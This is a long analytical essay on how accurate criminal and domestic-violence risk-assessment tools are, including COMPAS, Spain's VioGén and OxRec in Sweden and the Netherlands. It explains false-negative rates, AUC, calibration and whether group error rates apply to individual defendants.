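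In the paper's Broward County data, 17.3% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, and the high-risk category of COMPAS's violence score had a likelihood ratio of 4.3. About 47% of the people in that category were arrested for violence. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, only 12% would be arrested for violence, and a court would have to detain eight or nine high-risk people to prevent one violent offence.

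With the same inputs, the high-risk category caught 39.6% of violent reoffenders and wrongly included 9.2% of other defendants. At a base rate of 3%, 98% of defendants outside the category would not be arrested for violence, compared with 97% of all defendants. A lawyer could truthfully give a bail court the 98% figure even though the tool would have missed three in five of all defendants arrested for violence.

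These projections assume that a likelihood ratio from one Florida county, with a broad definition of violence, would be the same for rarer and more serious offences elsewhere. They also use arrests as the outcome and treat detention as certain to prevent the offence. The base rates come from people whom courts released, so if judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants is higher than the recorded one. The paper says this makes its analysis more conservative, but a higher base rate makes a tool's high ratings more reliable, which weakens its argument. The paper's check on this point is more persuasive. If the true rate were 6% rather than 3%, the required likelihood ratio would still be about 16.

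Recalibrating a tool so that its stated probabilities match observed rates does not help, because everyone stays in the same order of risk. A stricter cut-off could help, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* accepts that the PSA might reach 50% with an extreme one, but the tool would then flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence.

### VioGén and killings after a low rating

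VioGén is the Spanish police system for cases of violence against women by current or former partners. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007 and uses it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports abuse, an officer answers 35 questions about the case, and a formula uses the answers to rate her risk of another assault. Until recently there were five levels: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. The level determines how much protection the police provide, from follow-up calls to a 24-hour guard. Officers may overrule the rating, but officials told the New York Times that officers accept it about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, New York Times investigation published in The Star, 2024).

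The newspaper examined Spanish judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. Of these women, 55 (56%) had a negligible or low rating. Because all 98 women were killed, the 56% measures the share of killings that the ratings missed, not how often a low rating is wrong. This is the false-negative rate when killing is the outcome and "medium" is the cut-off. The danger to a woman with a low rating depends on how many other women had the same rating, and nearly all of them survived.

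Santos Hermoso and González Álvarez (2017), in *Homicidio de pareja en España (2007-2016)*, supply that missing denominator. One of the two worked at the Interior Ministry, which gave them access to the system's records. They found 81 women with a valid rating whose partners or former partners killed them between 2007 and 2016, and compared the women's last ratings with the average number of active cases at each level in 2013–2015. The last column below shows the average number of killings per year at each level divided by the number of active cases.

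| Last rating | Women killed, 2007–2016 | Average active cases | Killings per 100,000 cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 40 | 43,809 | 9 |
| Low | 24 | 13,200 | 18 |
| Medium | 13 | 2,861 | 45 |
| High | 4 | 124 | 323 |
| Extreme | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In this count, 64 of the 81 women (79%) had a negligible or low rating. The New York Times's lower figure covers different years and comes from different records. At these two levels, there was about one killing a year for every 9,000 active cases. The two levels contained 95% of all cases, so assigning the same ratings at random would have missed about 95% of the killings. The actual ratings were somewhat informative, as the rate of killing rises steeply from negligible to high. The rates are approximate because the killings and the caseload come from different periods and only four of the women had a high rating. Police protection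 may also have prevented some deaths at the upper levels, which would make those ratings look less accurate than they were.

The ministry defended VioGén by saying that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported abuse since 2007 were killed after an assessment. That figure is the base rate of killing, so it can't show whether the ratings were accurate. The ministry could have quoted the same figure if VioGén had rated every woman low risk and the police had still protected them as they did.

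Low ratings are wrong much more often about further abuse, which VioGén is designed to predict, than about death. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. These are false omission rates, and they are probably too low, because much abuse never reaches the police. Santos Hermoso and González Álvarez cite a survey in which only 28.5% of partner violence cases led to a police complaint. A woman rated low could therefore be told that her risk is one in seven for further harm or one in several thousand for death.

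The ministry objected that some killings in the newspaper's analysis happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The 2017 study largely avoids both problems because it uses each woman's last rating and includes only women who had reported the man who later killed them. Of the 81 women, 44 died within two months of that rating and 15 died more than a year after it. Santos Hermoso and González Álvarez make the stronger objection that the formula was never meant to predict killings and that the risk factors for killing may differ from those for repeated assault. That is a good defence of the formula, but it is less help to police who use the result to decide which women to protect from being killed.

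For them, the share of killings missed matters. If intensive protection begins at "medium", about four in five of these killings fall outside it. Extending it to "low" would have covered 41 of the 81 women instead of 17, but the police would have had to protect about 16,200 women at a time instead of 3,000. In some places, one officer already had more than 100 women to look after, according to a police union quoted in The Star.

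Spain has since tried to identify potentially lethal cases separately. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, reports 14,046 cases in August 2026 in which police saw a high probability of very serious or lethal violence, all of them rated medium or above. In such cases the system automatically recommends that the court order an expert forensic evaluation, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén a 31 10 2025* (2025). The system no longer has a "negligible" level, and 89,541 of the 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026 (84%) were rated low, as Elia reports in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026). By 23 November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women that year, 13 of whom had previously reported abuse. A false-negative rate does not count the other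 34, because the tool had not assessed their cases.

Low ratings have also influenced judges. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order after her husband had punched and choked her. The judge refused, citing her negligible risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and her family won a case against the state in 2020. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes what appears to be the same case, in which Spain's National Court held the ministry liable for protecting the victim poorly. In that account, the formula had produced a low rating, and officers lowered it to negligible without further enquiries.

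Another judge let a father keep seeing his two daughters, partly because police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, he killed both girls, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. VioGén did not begin to assess the danger to children until the following year.

Other judges give the rating less weight. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who hears gender violence cases in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes issues restraining orders for women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes sees no danger when the rating is medium or high. In the same report, reposted by Alliance for Hope, the criminologist Juan José Medina said that nobody had systematically studied how VioGén influences the courts.

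## Headline accuracy: percentage correct and area under the curve

Most studies that test a risk tool report no false-negative rate. They sum up the tool's accuracy in one figure, usually the area under the curve (AUC) and sometimes the percentage of predictions that were correct. A tool can do well on either measure while missing most of the people who go on to offend.

### Percentage correct

To get the percentage correct, researchers add the true positives to the true negatives and divide by everyone assessed. Among the 1,000 released Swedish prisoners, OxRec was right about 91 people who reoffended violently and 537 who did not:

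(91 + 537) / 1,000 = 63%

An official who rated everyone low would score 88%, beating the tool by 25 percentage points while missing every violent reoffender.

This happens because percentage correct gives every mistake the same weight. OxRec correctly flags 91 reoffenders whom the official misses, but wrongly flags 343 people whom the official gets right. A tool can score higher than the official only if more than half of its high ratings are right, which is hard when offending is rare. A developer could increase OxRec's percentage correct to about 88% by raising the cut-off until hardly anyone was rated high, but the tool would then miss nearly every violent reoffender.

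In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested COMPAS on 1,000 Broward County defendants, 11% of whom were arrested for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS's predictions about violence were correct 89% of the time, about the same as predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime. Slobogin concedes that predicting no arrests is best if the only aim is to be right most of the time, but calls it useless to a legal system that wants to identify the riskiest offenders.

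Percentage correct is more informative when about half the group offends. In the same sample, 48% were arrested for a new crime of any kind, so predicting that nobody would be arrested would be right 52% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, which is 13 percentage points better, although 65% sounds worse than 89%.

### How the AUC is calculated

The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, without using a cut-off. Suppose ten people have scores from 1 to 10, and the two who scored 6 and 9 go on to offend.

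1. Pair each offender with each non-offender. Two offenders and eight non-offenders make 16 pairs.
2. Count the pairs in which the offender had the higher score. The offender who scored 9 outranks seven non-offenders (everyone except the person who scored 10). The offender who scored 6 outranks five.
3. Divide by the number of pairs: (7 + 5) / 16 = 0.75.

A tie usually counts as half. Random scores would produce an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would produce 1.

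The name "area under the curve" comes from a graph that plots a tool's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The points form a curve. If each person who reoffended is paired with each person who did not, the area under the curve equals the share of pairs in which the person who reoffended scored higher. Slobogin wrongly describes the axes as the share of people rated high who reoffend and the share who do not. Those two shares always add up to 100%, so the points for every tool would fall on the same straight line.

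It is easy to read an AUC of 0.75 as "75% of predictions are right". In the example, the percentage correct depends on where the cut-off is:

| Rated high at or above | Offenders missed (false-negative rate) | Non-offenders rated high (false-positive rate) | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 2 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 40% |
| 6 | 0 of 2 (0%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 70% |
| 9 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 80% |
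| 10 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 70% |

The AUC is 0.75 in every row, while the false-negative rate ranges from 0% to 100%. Real tools can also have widely varying false-negative rates at a single AUC. In the English test of OxRec, the one-year AUC was 0.71, and the tool missed between 0% and 56% of violent reoffenders, depending on the cut-off.

The AUC also doesn't determine how likely one person is to offend. If there were ten non-offenders at each of those eight scores instead of one, the offenders would win 120 of 160 pairs, so the AUC would still be 0.75. But the share of people scoring 6 or more who offend would fall from 2 in 5 to 2 in 32. A judge considers one defendant and is never asked to pick the future offender from a pair known to contain exactly one.

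### The case for the AUC

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it describes the tool separately from the population. Its defenders see this as its main strength. The psychiatrist Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, argues this point with the example of an airport metal detector. One passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, and the alarm sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones.

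Of a million passengers, 1,000 are armed, and the detector catches 999 of them. It also sounds for 99,900 of the 999,000 unarmed passengers, so 99% of its alarms are false. (The article gives 99,999 false alarms, an arithmetic error that hardly changes the percentages.) The detector classifies 90% of passengers correctly, whereas a broken one that never sounded would classify 99.9% correctly. If technicians made the detector more sensitive, and it then caught 99.99% of armed passengers but cleared only 80% of unarmed ones, its percentage correct would drop to 80%.

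Few people would call this a bad detector. Its sensitivity and specificity imply an AUC of about 0.95 or more, however rare weapons are. The other figures look poor because hardly anyone carries a weapon.

Mossman thought that violence prediction had gained a bad reputation in the same way. In 1981 John Monahan concluded from the best studies available that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one of three predictions of violence. Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court relied on that finding in 1983 when he wrote that such testimony was wrong two times out of three. In one of the studies Monahan reviewed, clinicians predicted that 49 people would be violent, and only 35% of them were within five years. They predicted that 386 others would not be violent, and 92% of those were not. Mossman estimated an AUC of 0.76 for this study and called the clinicians reasonably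 accurate.

The percentages imply that about 17 of the 49 and 31 of the 386 were violent. The clinicians therefore missed about 31 of 48 violent people, a false-negative rate of about 65%. A court worried about missed offenders could not work out that rate from the AUC of 0.76 alone.

The metal detector is also an easy case because a false alarm delays a passenger by only a minute or two. A false positive in court can deprive someone of their liberty, so the share of positive results that are false matters much more there. Mossman accepts that false positives and false negatives both have serious consequences in predicting violence.

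Mossman also doubted that a good AUC makes a tool useful. He imagined an instrument with an AUC of 0.83, well above the average for actuarial tools at the time, applied to 320 psychiatric inpatients of whom 80 will be seriously violent. With one reasonable cut-off, 120 patients are rated high and half of them are violent. The other 200 are rated low, and 20 of them (10%) are violent. The tool is right about 75% of patients, the same as if staff had rated everyone low. He thought most clinicians would take much the same precautions with a patient whose risk was 10% as with one whose risk was 50%.

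A stricter definition of "low" doesn't solve this, because it leaves most patients unclassified. If low risk means about a 2% chance of serious violence, which was roughly the yearly figure for people without a psychiatric diagnosis, the instrument can identify only 47 low-risk patients. Of the other 273, 29% are violent, little different from the 25% in the whole group. Mossman thought a tool would need to be nearly infallible to help. With an AUC of 0.99, it could sort the patients into a low group with a 1.7% risk and a high group with an 86% risk.

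Silva (2020), a psychiatrist in a forensic hospital, considers the AUC's independence from the base rate a weakness. In *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, he objects that the measure has very little relevance to clinical practice because it ignores how hard prediction becomes when violence is rare. Other areas of medicine, he writes, usually quote the positive predictive value. Silva and Mossman disagree less than it seems, because the AUC is a fair way to compare two tools tested on the same people but isn't enough for a clinician or a judge to decide what to do about any one of those people.

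### Calibration

A tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the rates later observed. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 people a 10% chance of offending, about ten of them will offend. The AUC cannot test calibration because it uses only the order of the scores, so doubling or halving everyone's probability leaves the AUC unchanged.

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a tool with a perfect AUC can have an inaccurate cut-off for high risk. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people offend, and that a tool had given each of those 20 a 10% probability of offending and each of the other 80 a 5% probability. Every offender ranks above every non-offender, so the AUC is 1. But the tool predicted only six offenders (20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.05), and a 50% cut-off would miss all 20.

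Researchers often express calibration as the expected number of offenders divided by the observed number. A perfectly calibrated tool scores 1, and the tool in the example scores 0.3. A tool can also score 1 for the whole group while overestimating risk for some people and underestimating it for others, because the errors cancel out.

When Beaudry and colleagues first applied the Swedish OxRec model in England, the actual risk of violent reoffending was two to three times what the model predicted. This was partly because the English data counted people whom police suspected of a violent offence, while the Swedish data counted only convictions. Someone with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of 40% to 60%, so a court using a cut-off of 30% would have wrongly rated that person as low risk. The researchers rescaled the predictions, which fixed most of the problem. Rescaling kept everyone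 in the same order, so the AUC would have been 0.71 before the correction too, even though the model was underestimating risk.

### What validation studies publish

Three recent reviews show that researchers rarely publish any accuracy measure besides the AUC. Fazel and colleagues covered 11 tools that courts commonly use at sentencing. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covered 36 tools tested on patients after discharge from secure hospitals. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) covered the 2013 revision of the VRAG.

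| | Sentencing tools (2022) | Forensic psychiatry (2023) | VRAG-R (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 36 | 50 | 15 |
| People | 597,665 | 10,460 | 3,932 |
| AUC | 0.57–0.75 across 16 large independent studies | 0.64–0.72 for violence, pooled by tool | 0.72 for violence, 0.71 for any offence, 0.65 for sexual offences, pooled |
| Studies reporting calibration | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High risk of bias | 14 of the 16 | 49 of 50 | 15 of 15 |

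The bias ratings come from a checklist designed for medicine, and the first two reviews warn that it may be too strict for research on crime.

In the sentencing review, most studies did not report false positives and false negatives, and only one plotted sensitivity and specificity across a range of cut-offs. The two studies that reported calibration both tested the Static-99. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many sexual reoffenders as the researchers observed. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, with a margin of error that included perfect calibration. Fazel and colleagues found no eligible validation study for two of the 11 tools, and only the developers had tested two others. Small studies and studies involving a tool's developers tended to report higher AUCs.

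Many of the American studies were limited to one state's records. If someone with a low rating moves away and offends in another state, such a study counts the rating as correct rather than as a false negative.

Ogonah and colleagues found that 41 of the 50 studies they reviewed reported only the AUC. In the other nine, sensitivity for violent reoffending ranged from 33% to 80%, so the tools missed between 20% and 67% of the patients who reoffended violently. A court could not work out the false-negative rate from the pooled AUCs, which all lie close to 0.7. The range does not show which tools are better, because the studies also used different cut-offs and follow-up periods. The review recommends that hospitals not use a tool to decide how long patients stay unless studies have shown that its sensitivity is high.

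Au and colleagues planned to summarise calibration for the VRAG-R but found too little data. All 15 studies they included reported the AUC, but only two also reported a statistical test of calibration. None of the studies took place in the United States. The two studies of violence inside hospitals did not find that the VRAG-R predicted it.

Researchers disagree on how to describe these figures. The VRAG's developers call an AUC of 0.71 or more high, while Au and colleagues call 0.71 and 0.72 acceptable. The sentencing review set no thresholds for the AUC, because published ones are inconsistent and depend on how a tool is used, but it rated the tools' performance as poor to moderate. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of newer prediction models, calls a typical AUC of 0.74 good because the scale runs from 0 (no predictability) to 1. But a tool with no predictive power scores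 0.5, so 0.74 is only about halfway between chance and perfect prediction. That review also found that complex models did about as well as logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, so more sophisticated software has not obviously improved on the best AUCs. Slobogin wrote in 2026 that very few techniques do better than 0.75.

### What modest accuracy should be compared with

A court that rejects a tool with an AUC of 0.7 still has to estimate risk, so it has to compare the tool's errors with the errors people make without it. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants'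 predictions of who would reoffend within two years were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS's were right 65% of the time. A simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 facts.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few facts, all strongly related to reoffending, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Judges sort through far more material and may never find out what happened to the people they released. Lin and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with 645 participants, in which only some people received feedback and some saw ten additional facts about each offender.

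Under the original conditions the result was nearly the same, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But when the question was about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were arrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for people who received feedback and 60% for people who did not. Participants without feedback overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

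The gap between 60% and 89% exaggerates how much better the tool is at avoiding missed offenders, since predicting no violence at all would also score 89%. Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting people and tools each pick the riskiest half of a group, so that each flagged the same number of people. The share of reoffenders left in the other half is a false-negative rate. The next table gives the results for participants who saw the additional facts and received no feedback. The tool was the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), and the researchers also fitted their own statistical model.

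| Reoffenders missed when half the group is flagged | 9% returned to prison (1,954 people) | 29% were rearrested (311 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42% | 43% |
| LSI-R | 26% | 38% |
| Researchers' statistical model | 20% | 34% |
| Flagging people at random | 50% | 50% |

The tool missed fewer reoffenders in both groups, by 16 percentage points in one and five in the other. When participants saw only a few basic facts, they generally ranked people about as well as the tools did. Additional facts improved the statistical models but made participants neither better nor worse.

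Slobogin relies on this study to argue that expert testimony based on a valid tool will usually help a court. He describes the additional facts as the kind of noise judges face at a hearing, but all of them were relevant to reoffending. Lin and colleagues expected irrelevant or distracting material to increase the tools' advantage, but left that for future studies to test. Their participants were members of the public, so the experiments do not measure how many reoffenders a judge would miss.

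Broader evidence also favours the tools over unstructured judgment. Viljoen, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, led a review of nine earlier reviews because the tools were widely believed to be more accurate but the quality of the evidence was unclear. A later meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only studies that had compared the two directly. Across 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, the tools' total scores predicted both violence and offending in general significantly better than unstructured judgment did. Because the meta-analysis tested total scores, it does not show how accurate judges' decisions are after they have seen a score and perhaps overruled it.

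## Whether a published error rate applies to the person in court

When a lawyer quotes a tool's error rate at a hearing, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. In a study, the tool had this error rate.
2. The same tool rated this defendant.
3. So the error rate bears on this defendant.

A court can't assume that a published error rate applies to the person before it if the researchers miscounted who offended or if the court's software differs from the version they studied. Some judges and psychologists also reject applying the rate to one person, because they think figures about a group can't support a judgment about an individual.

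### Errors in counting who offended

Researchers use police, court or prison records to identify who offended. These records miss people who were not caught and can include people who did not reoffend. Courts also keep some people in custody, where they have little chance to commit the offence the tool predicted, and supervision stops others from committing it.

The next table shows how each problem could distort OxRec's false-negative rate in Sweden, where the tool missed 29 of every 120 people who reoffended violently. The sizes of the problems are hypothetical.

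| Problem | False-negative rate in the records | False-negative rate without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Police catch half of the violent reoffenders rated high and a quarter of those rated low | 29 / 120 = 24% | 116 / 298 = 39% |
| The records wrongly list 20 non-offenders as offenders | 41 / 140 = 29% | 29 / 120 = 24% |
| Courts keep half of the people rated high in custody | 29 / 75 = 39% | 29 / 120 = 24% |
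| Supervision prevents a third of the violent reoffending among people rated high | 29 / 90 = 32% | 29 / 120 = 24% |

If police catch the same share of offenders in the low-rated and high-rated groups, undetected offending doesn't change the measured false-negative rate, because it reduces the count of low-rated offenders and the count of all offenders by the same proportion. The measured rate is too low if low-rated offenders are more likely to escape notice, which is plausible wherever a high rating brings closer supervision. The measured false omission rate is too low whenever any low-rated offenders escape notice. If the Swedish records included only half of the low-rated offenders, OxRec's true false omission rate would be about 10% instead of 5%.

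Researchers who count arrests rather than convictions can identify more reoffenders, but they also count some people who did nothing. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object to arrests partly for this reason. They studied RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalan prisons, and found that even a return to prison doesn't always mean a new crime, because court cases can take so long that a person finishes one sentence and then goes back to prison for a crime committed before it. Wrongly counting people as reoffenders usually raises the measured false-negative rate, because any tool that beats chance gives low ratings to a larger share of non-reoffenders than of reoffenders (61% against 24% for OxRec).

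Detention removes people from a study, and most of them have high risk ratings. Some would have offended if released and counted as correct predictions, so the measured false-negative rate is too high. The rate can instead be too low if judges detain people for reasons the tool ignores, such as a threat against a witness, because some of those people have low ratings and would have become false negatives.

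When supervision stops a person rated high from reoffending, a correct rating is counted as a false positive, and the measured false-negative rate rises. But officers who watch people closely discover more of their offences, which lowers the rate. Both effects may be present in a study of people on probation, and the published rate doesn't show which is larger. Neither affects the false omission rate if only people rated high are supervised. If people rated low were supervised too, a defendant released without supervision may be more dangerous than the published false omission rate suggests.

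### The Dutch version of OxRec

Dutch courts received OxRec ratings for about seven years before anyone found that the software did not match the published model. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted the tool in 2018. By 2023–24 they used it more than 43,500 times a year, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (the Dutch justice inspectorate).

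A probation officer answers 13 questions about the person, and the software calculates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* gives the cut-offs for the two-year risk. For any offence, "low" means below 30% and "high" means 50% or more. For violence, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. The results go into an appendix to the probation report, which the defendant, prosecutor and judge all receive. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that referred to an OxRec result, always the one for general reoffending.

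Before the launch, OxRec's developers tested it on data from 15,401 Dutch people. It greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers scaled down everyone's result. Any error rate from that study describes the adjusted model. When the inspectors examined the program code in 2025, they found three departures from it, all present since 2018:

- The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison. Prisoners' risk came out too low and other people's too high.
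- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there at all. The swap happened to cancel this fault, because it gave them the prisoners' formula anyway.
- In the calculation for general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571. This made the risk too low for people who misused drugs.

The Dutch version also leaves out two items from the Swedish model. It scores everyone as having no severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so people who do have one get too low a score. To avoid discrimination, it omits migration background and gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for it, because that share of the original Swedish prisoners had such a background. The Dutch validation study left out the same two items, so its error rates reflect their absence, but not the faults in the code.

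The inspectors measured the combined effect of the faults and omissions by calculating the result for every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, with both the faulty version and the model as designed.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate, where the risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
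| Average overestimate, where the risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The widely quoted figures of 21% and 6% are the shares of possible answer sets that fell into the wrong category. They aren't shares of defendants, because a set of answers that fits thousands of people counted the same as one that fits nobody. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time. This confuses a wrong category with a failed prediction, since the inspectors did not compare the ratings with what people went on to do.

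Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the faults arose in local software that the developers had no part in, and that the inspectorate had overstated their effect. His team simulated 100,000 individuals and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%, presumably meaning one percentage point. He also thought leaving out severe mental illness could have only a minimal impact, because no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such a condition.

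The two simulations may be compatible. The inspectorate's averages for violence were about one point, and the answer sets with the largest errors for general reoffending may be rare among real defendants. But the swapped formulas pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so if Fazel's team let overestimates offset underestimates, an average of one point could hide much bigger errors for particular people. The argument about severe mental illness is also about the average, so it doesn't help a court whose defendant has psychosis.

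Neither simulation shows how the faults affected the false-negative rate, though the direction of the effect is clear for some defendants. The swap lowered prisoners' scores, so on its own it can only have increased the number of reoffenders OxRec missed among them. It had the opposite effect for people outside prison.

The inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the organisations needed time to prepare new working arrangements and could not responsibly have stopped sooner.

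Nobody knows whether the faults changed any sentence or release. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains that an officer's judgment can't be reconstructed afterwards. Jessica Westerik, the director of one probation organisation, could not rule out that people had left prison too early or served longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. In a second set of answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary said she knew of no case in which someone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment. That is weak reassurance if nobody can trace the effects. She promised parliament an update in autumn 2026 that would also cover how changes to the tools affect public safety.

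### Whether the study fits the defendant

Even when the software works correctly, its published error rate is misleading if the people in the study were too different from the defendant. Slobogin argues that courts should exclude expert testimony in such cases, no matter how accurate the tool was in the study sample. The relevant differences include age, criminal history, diagnosis, treatment and country. He accepts that no study could match a defendant on everything, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

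The offence and the period must also match. Many commitment laws require a risk of substantial bodily harm, while some tools count simple assaults as violence. Many tools also predict over several years, but a defendant detained before trial may be held for only a few months. A study's "missed offender" may therefore be someone whose offence would not have justified detention, or who committed it long after the case ended.

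The Dutch dispute shows how hard it can be to decide whether a study applies to the person being assessed. OxRec's weights are based on data from Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch staff also applied them to people who had not been convicted of anything. Eleven of the 13 items were defined differently in the Netherlands. For example, Sweden counted only paid work as having a job, while the Dutch also counted volunteering and looking after children. The tool's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

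Fazel rejected the claim that the tool relied on old Swedish data, because the developers had revised it for the Dutch population. The revision corrected the average level of risk but kept the Swedish weights, so it could not correct for any item that predicts reoffending less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden.

Some tools have no local validation study. Dutch probation officers also use the STABLE-2007 and the ACUTE-2007 for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, together about 1,500 times a year. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found no sign that anyone had validated either tool on Dutch offenders, but the ministry saw no need to suspend them.

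An error rate from a well-matched group can also become outdated. Slobogin lists changes in the population, in policing and in alternatives to prison, any of which can alter how many people reoffend or get caught. The Dutch validation of OxRec used a sample from 2011–12 and, according to the Algorithm Register, was being repeated as of February 2026.

Finally, the rating that reaches the judge may differ from the tool's. Dutch officers give a final rating after seeing OxRec's result, and in 2023–24 the two agreed in 78% of cases. A published error rate for OxRec doesn't apply to the final ratings in the other 22%. Slobogin warns that such adjustments often make predictions less accurate, sometimes because the evaluator counts a factor, such as criminal history, that the formula already includes. The tool's original score may also still be used after it has been adjusted. Singh and Castillo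 cite press reports that Catalan prosecutors opposed parole by quoting high RisCanvi scores, even though prison staff had already lowered those scores and given their reasons.

### Group figures and individual margins of error

In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that actuarial tools cannot estimate one person's risk precisely enough to be useful. They examined the VRAG and the Static-99, and OxRec's Swedish figures can also illustrate their method.

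About 4,470 people in the one-year test had a low rating, and 5% of them reoffended violently. Another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different percentage. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this kind of chance variation. Hart, Michie and Cooke used a standard formula in which *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

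The interval for OxRec's low group as a whole runs from 4.4% to 5.7%. Hart, Michie and Cooke set *n* to 1 to get a margin of error for an individual. With that method, the interval runs from 0% to 81% for someone with a low OxRec rating and from 1% to 87% for someone with a high rating, so the two overlap almost completely. From results like these, they concluded that individual estimates were virtually meaningless and that courts and clinicians should use the tools with great caution or not at all.

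The calculation for groups is sound, but the one for individuals is not. The *n* in the formula is the number of people the researchers observed. Setting it to 1 treats the reoffending rate as if they had estimated it by following one person, when they followed thousands. With *n* at 1, the interval is at least 79 percentage points wide for any tool. Even if nobody in a low-risk group of a million people had ever offended, the formula would give each member a range of 0% to 79%.

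The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid reviewed the argument in 2015 and found it seriously mistaken. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard had objected in 2010 that a court can learn nothing about a tool's accuracy from individual intervals. A person either offends or does not, so the outcome remains uncertain even when the probability is well established. Similarly, someone can know that a fair die lands on six one time in six without knowing what the next roll will be.

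Some of the criticism is valid. If a study had 100 people with a low rating and five of them offended, the 95% confidence interval would be 2% to 11%, and a court should hear that range as well as the 5%. People within a group also differ in risk. OxRec's low group in the Swedish test contained everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, so a rate of 5% is too high for some and too low for others. If the tool gives a probability for the defendant, that is a better starting point than the error rate of the whole low group.

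### Courts that rejected group evidence

Some judges have excluded group figures simply because they come from other people. Justice Coyne of the Minnesota Supreme Court wrote in *In re Linehan* that statistics about other people's violence were irrelevant to the case. According to Slobogin, courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded testimony about group risk because it was not "individualized" or "particularized".

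Slobogin had already answered this objection in work with the legal scholar David Faigman and the psychologist John Monahan. They distinguish *framework* testimony, which describes what is generally true, from *diagnostic* testimony, which describes the particular person. Testimony that people with a certain history tend to react violently to insults is framework testimony, while testimony that this defendant has done so before is diagnostic. Most testimony about risk is framework testimony, even when it sounds personal. A psychiatrist who has interviewed the defendant still relies on research and earlier patients to interpret what the defendant said.

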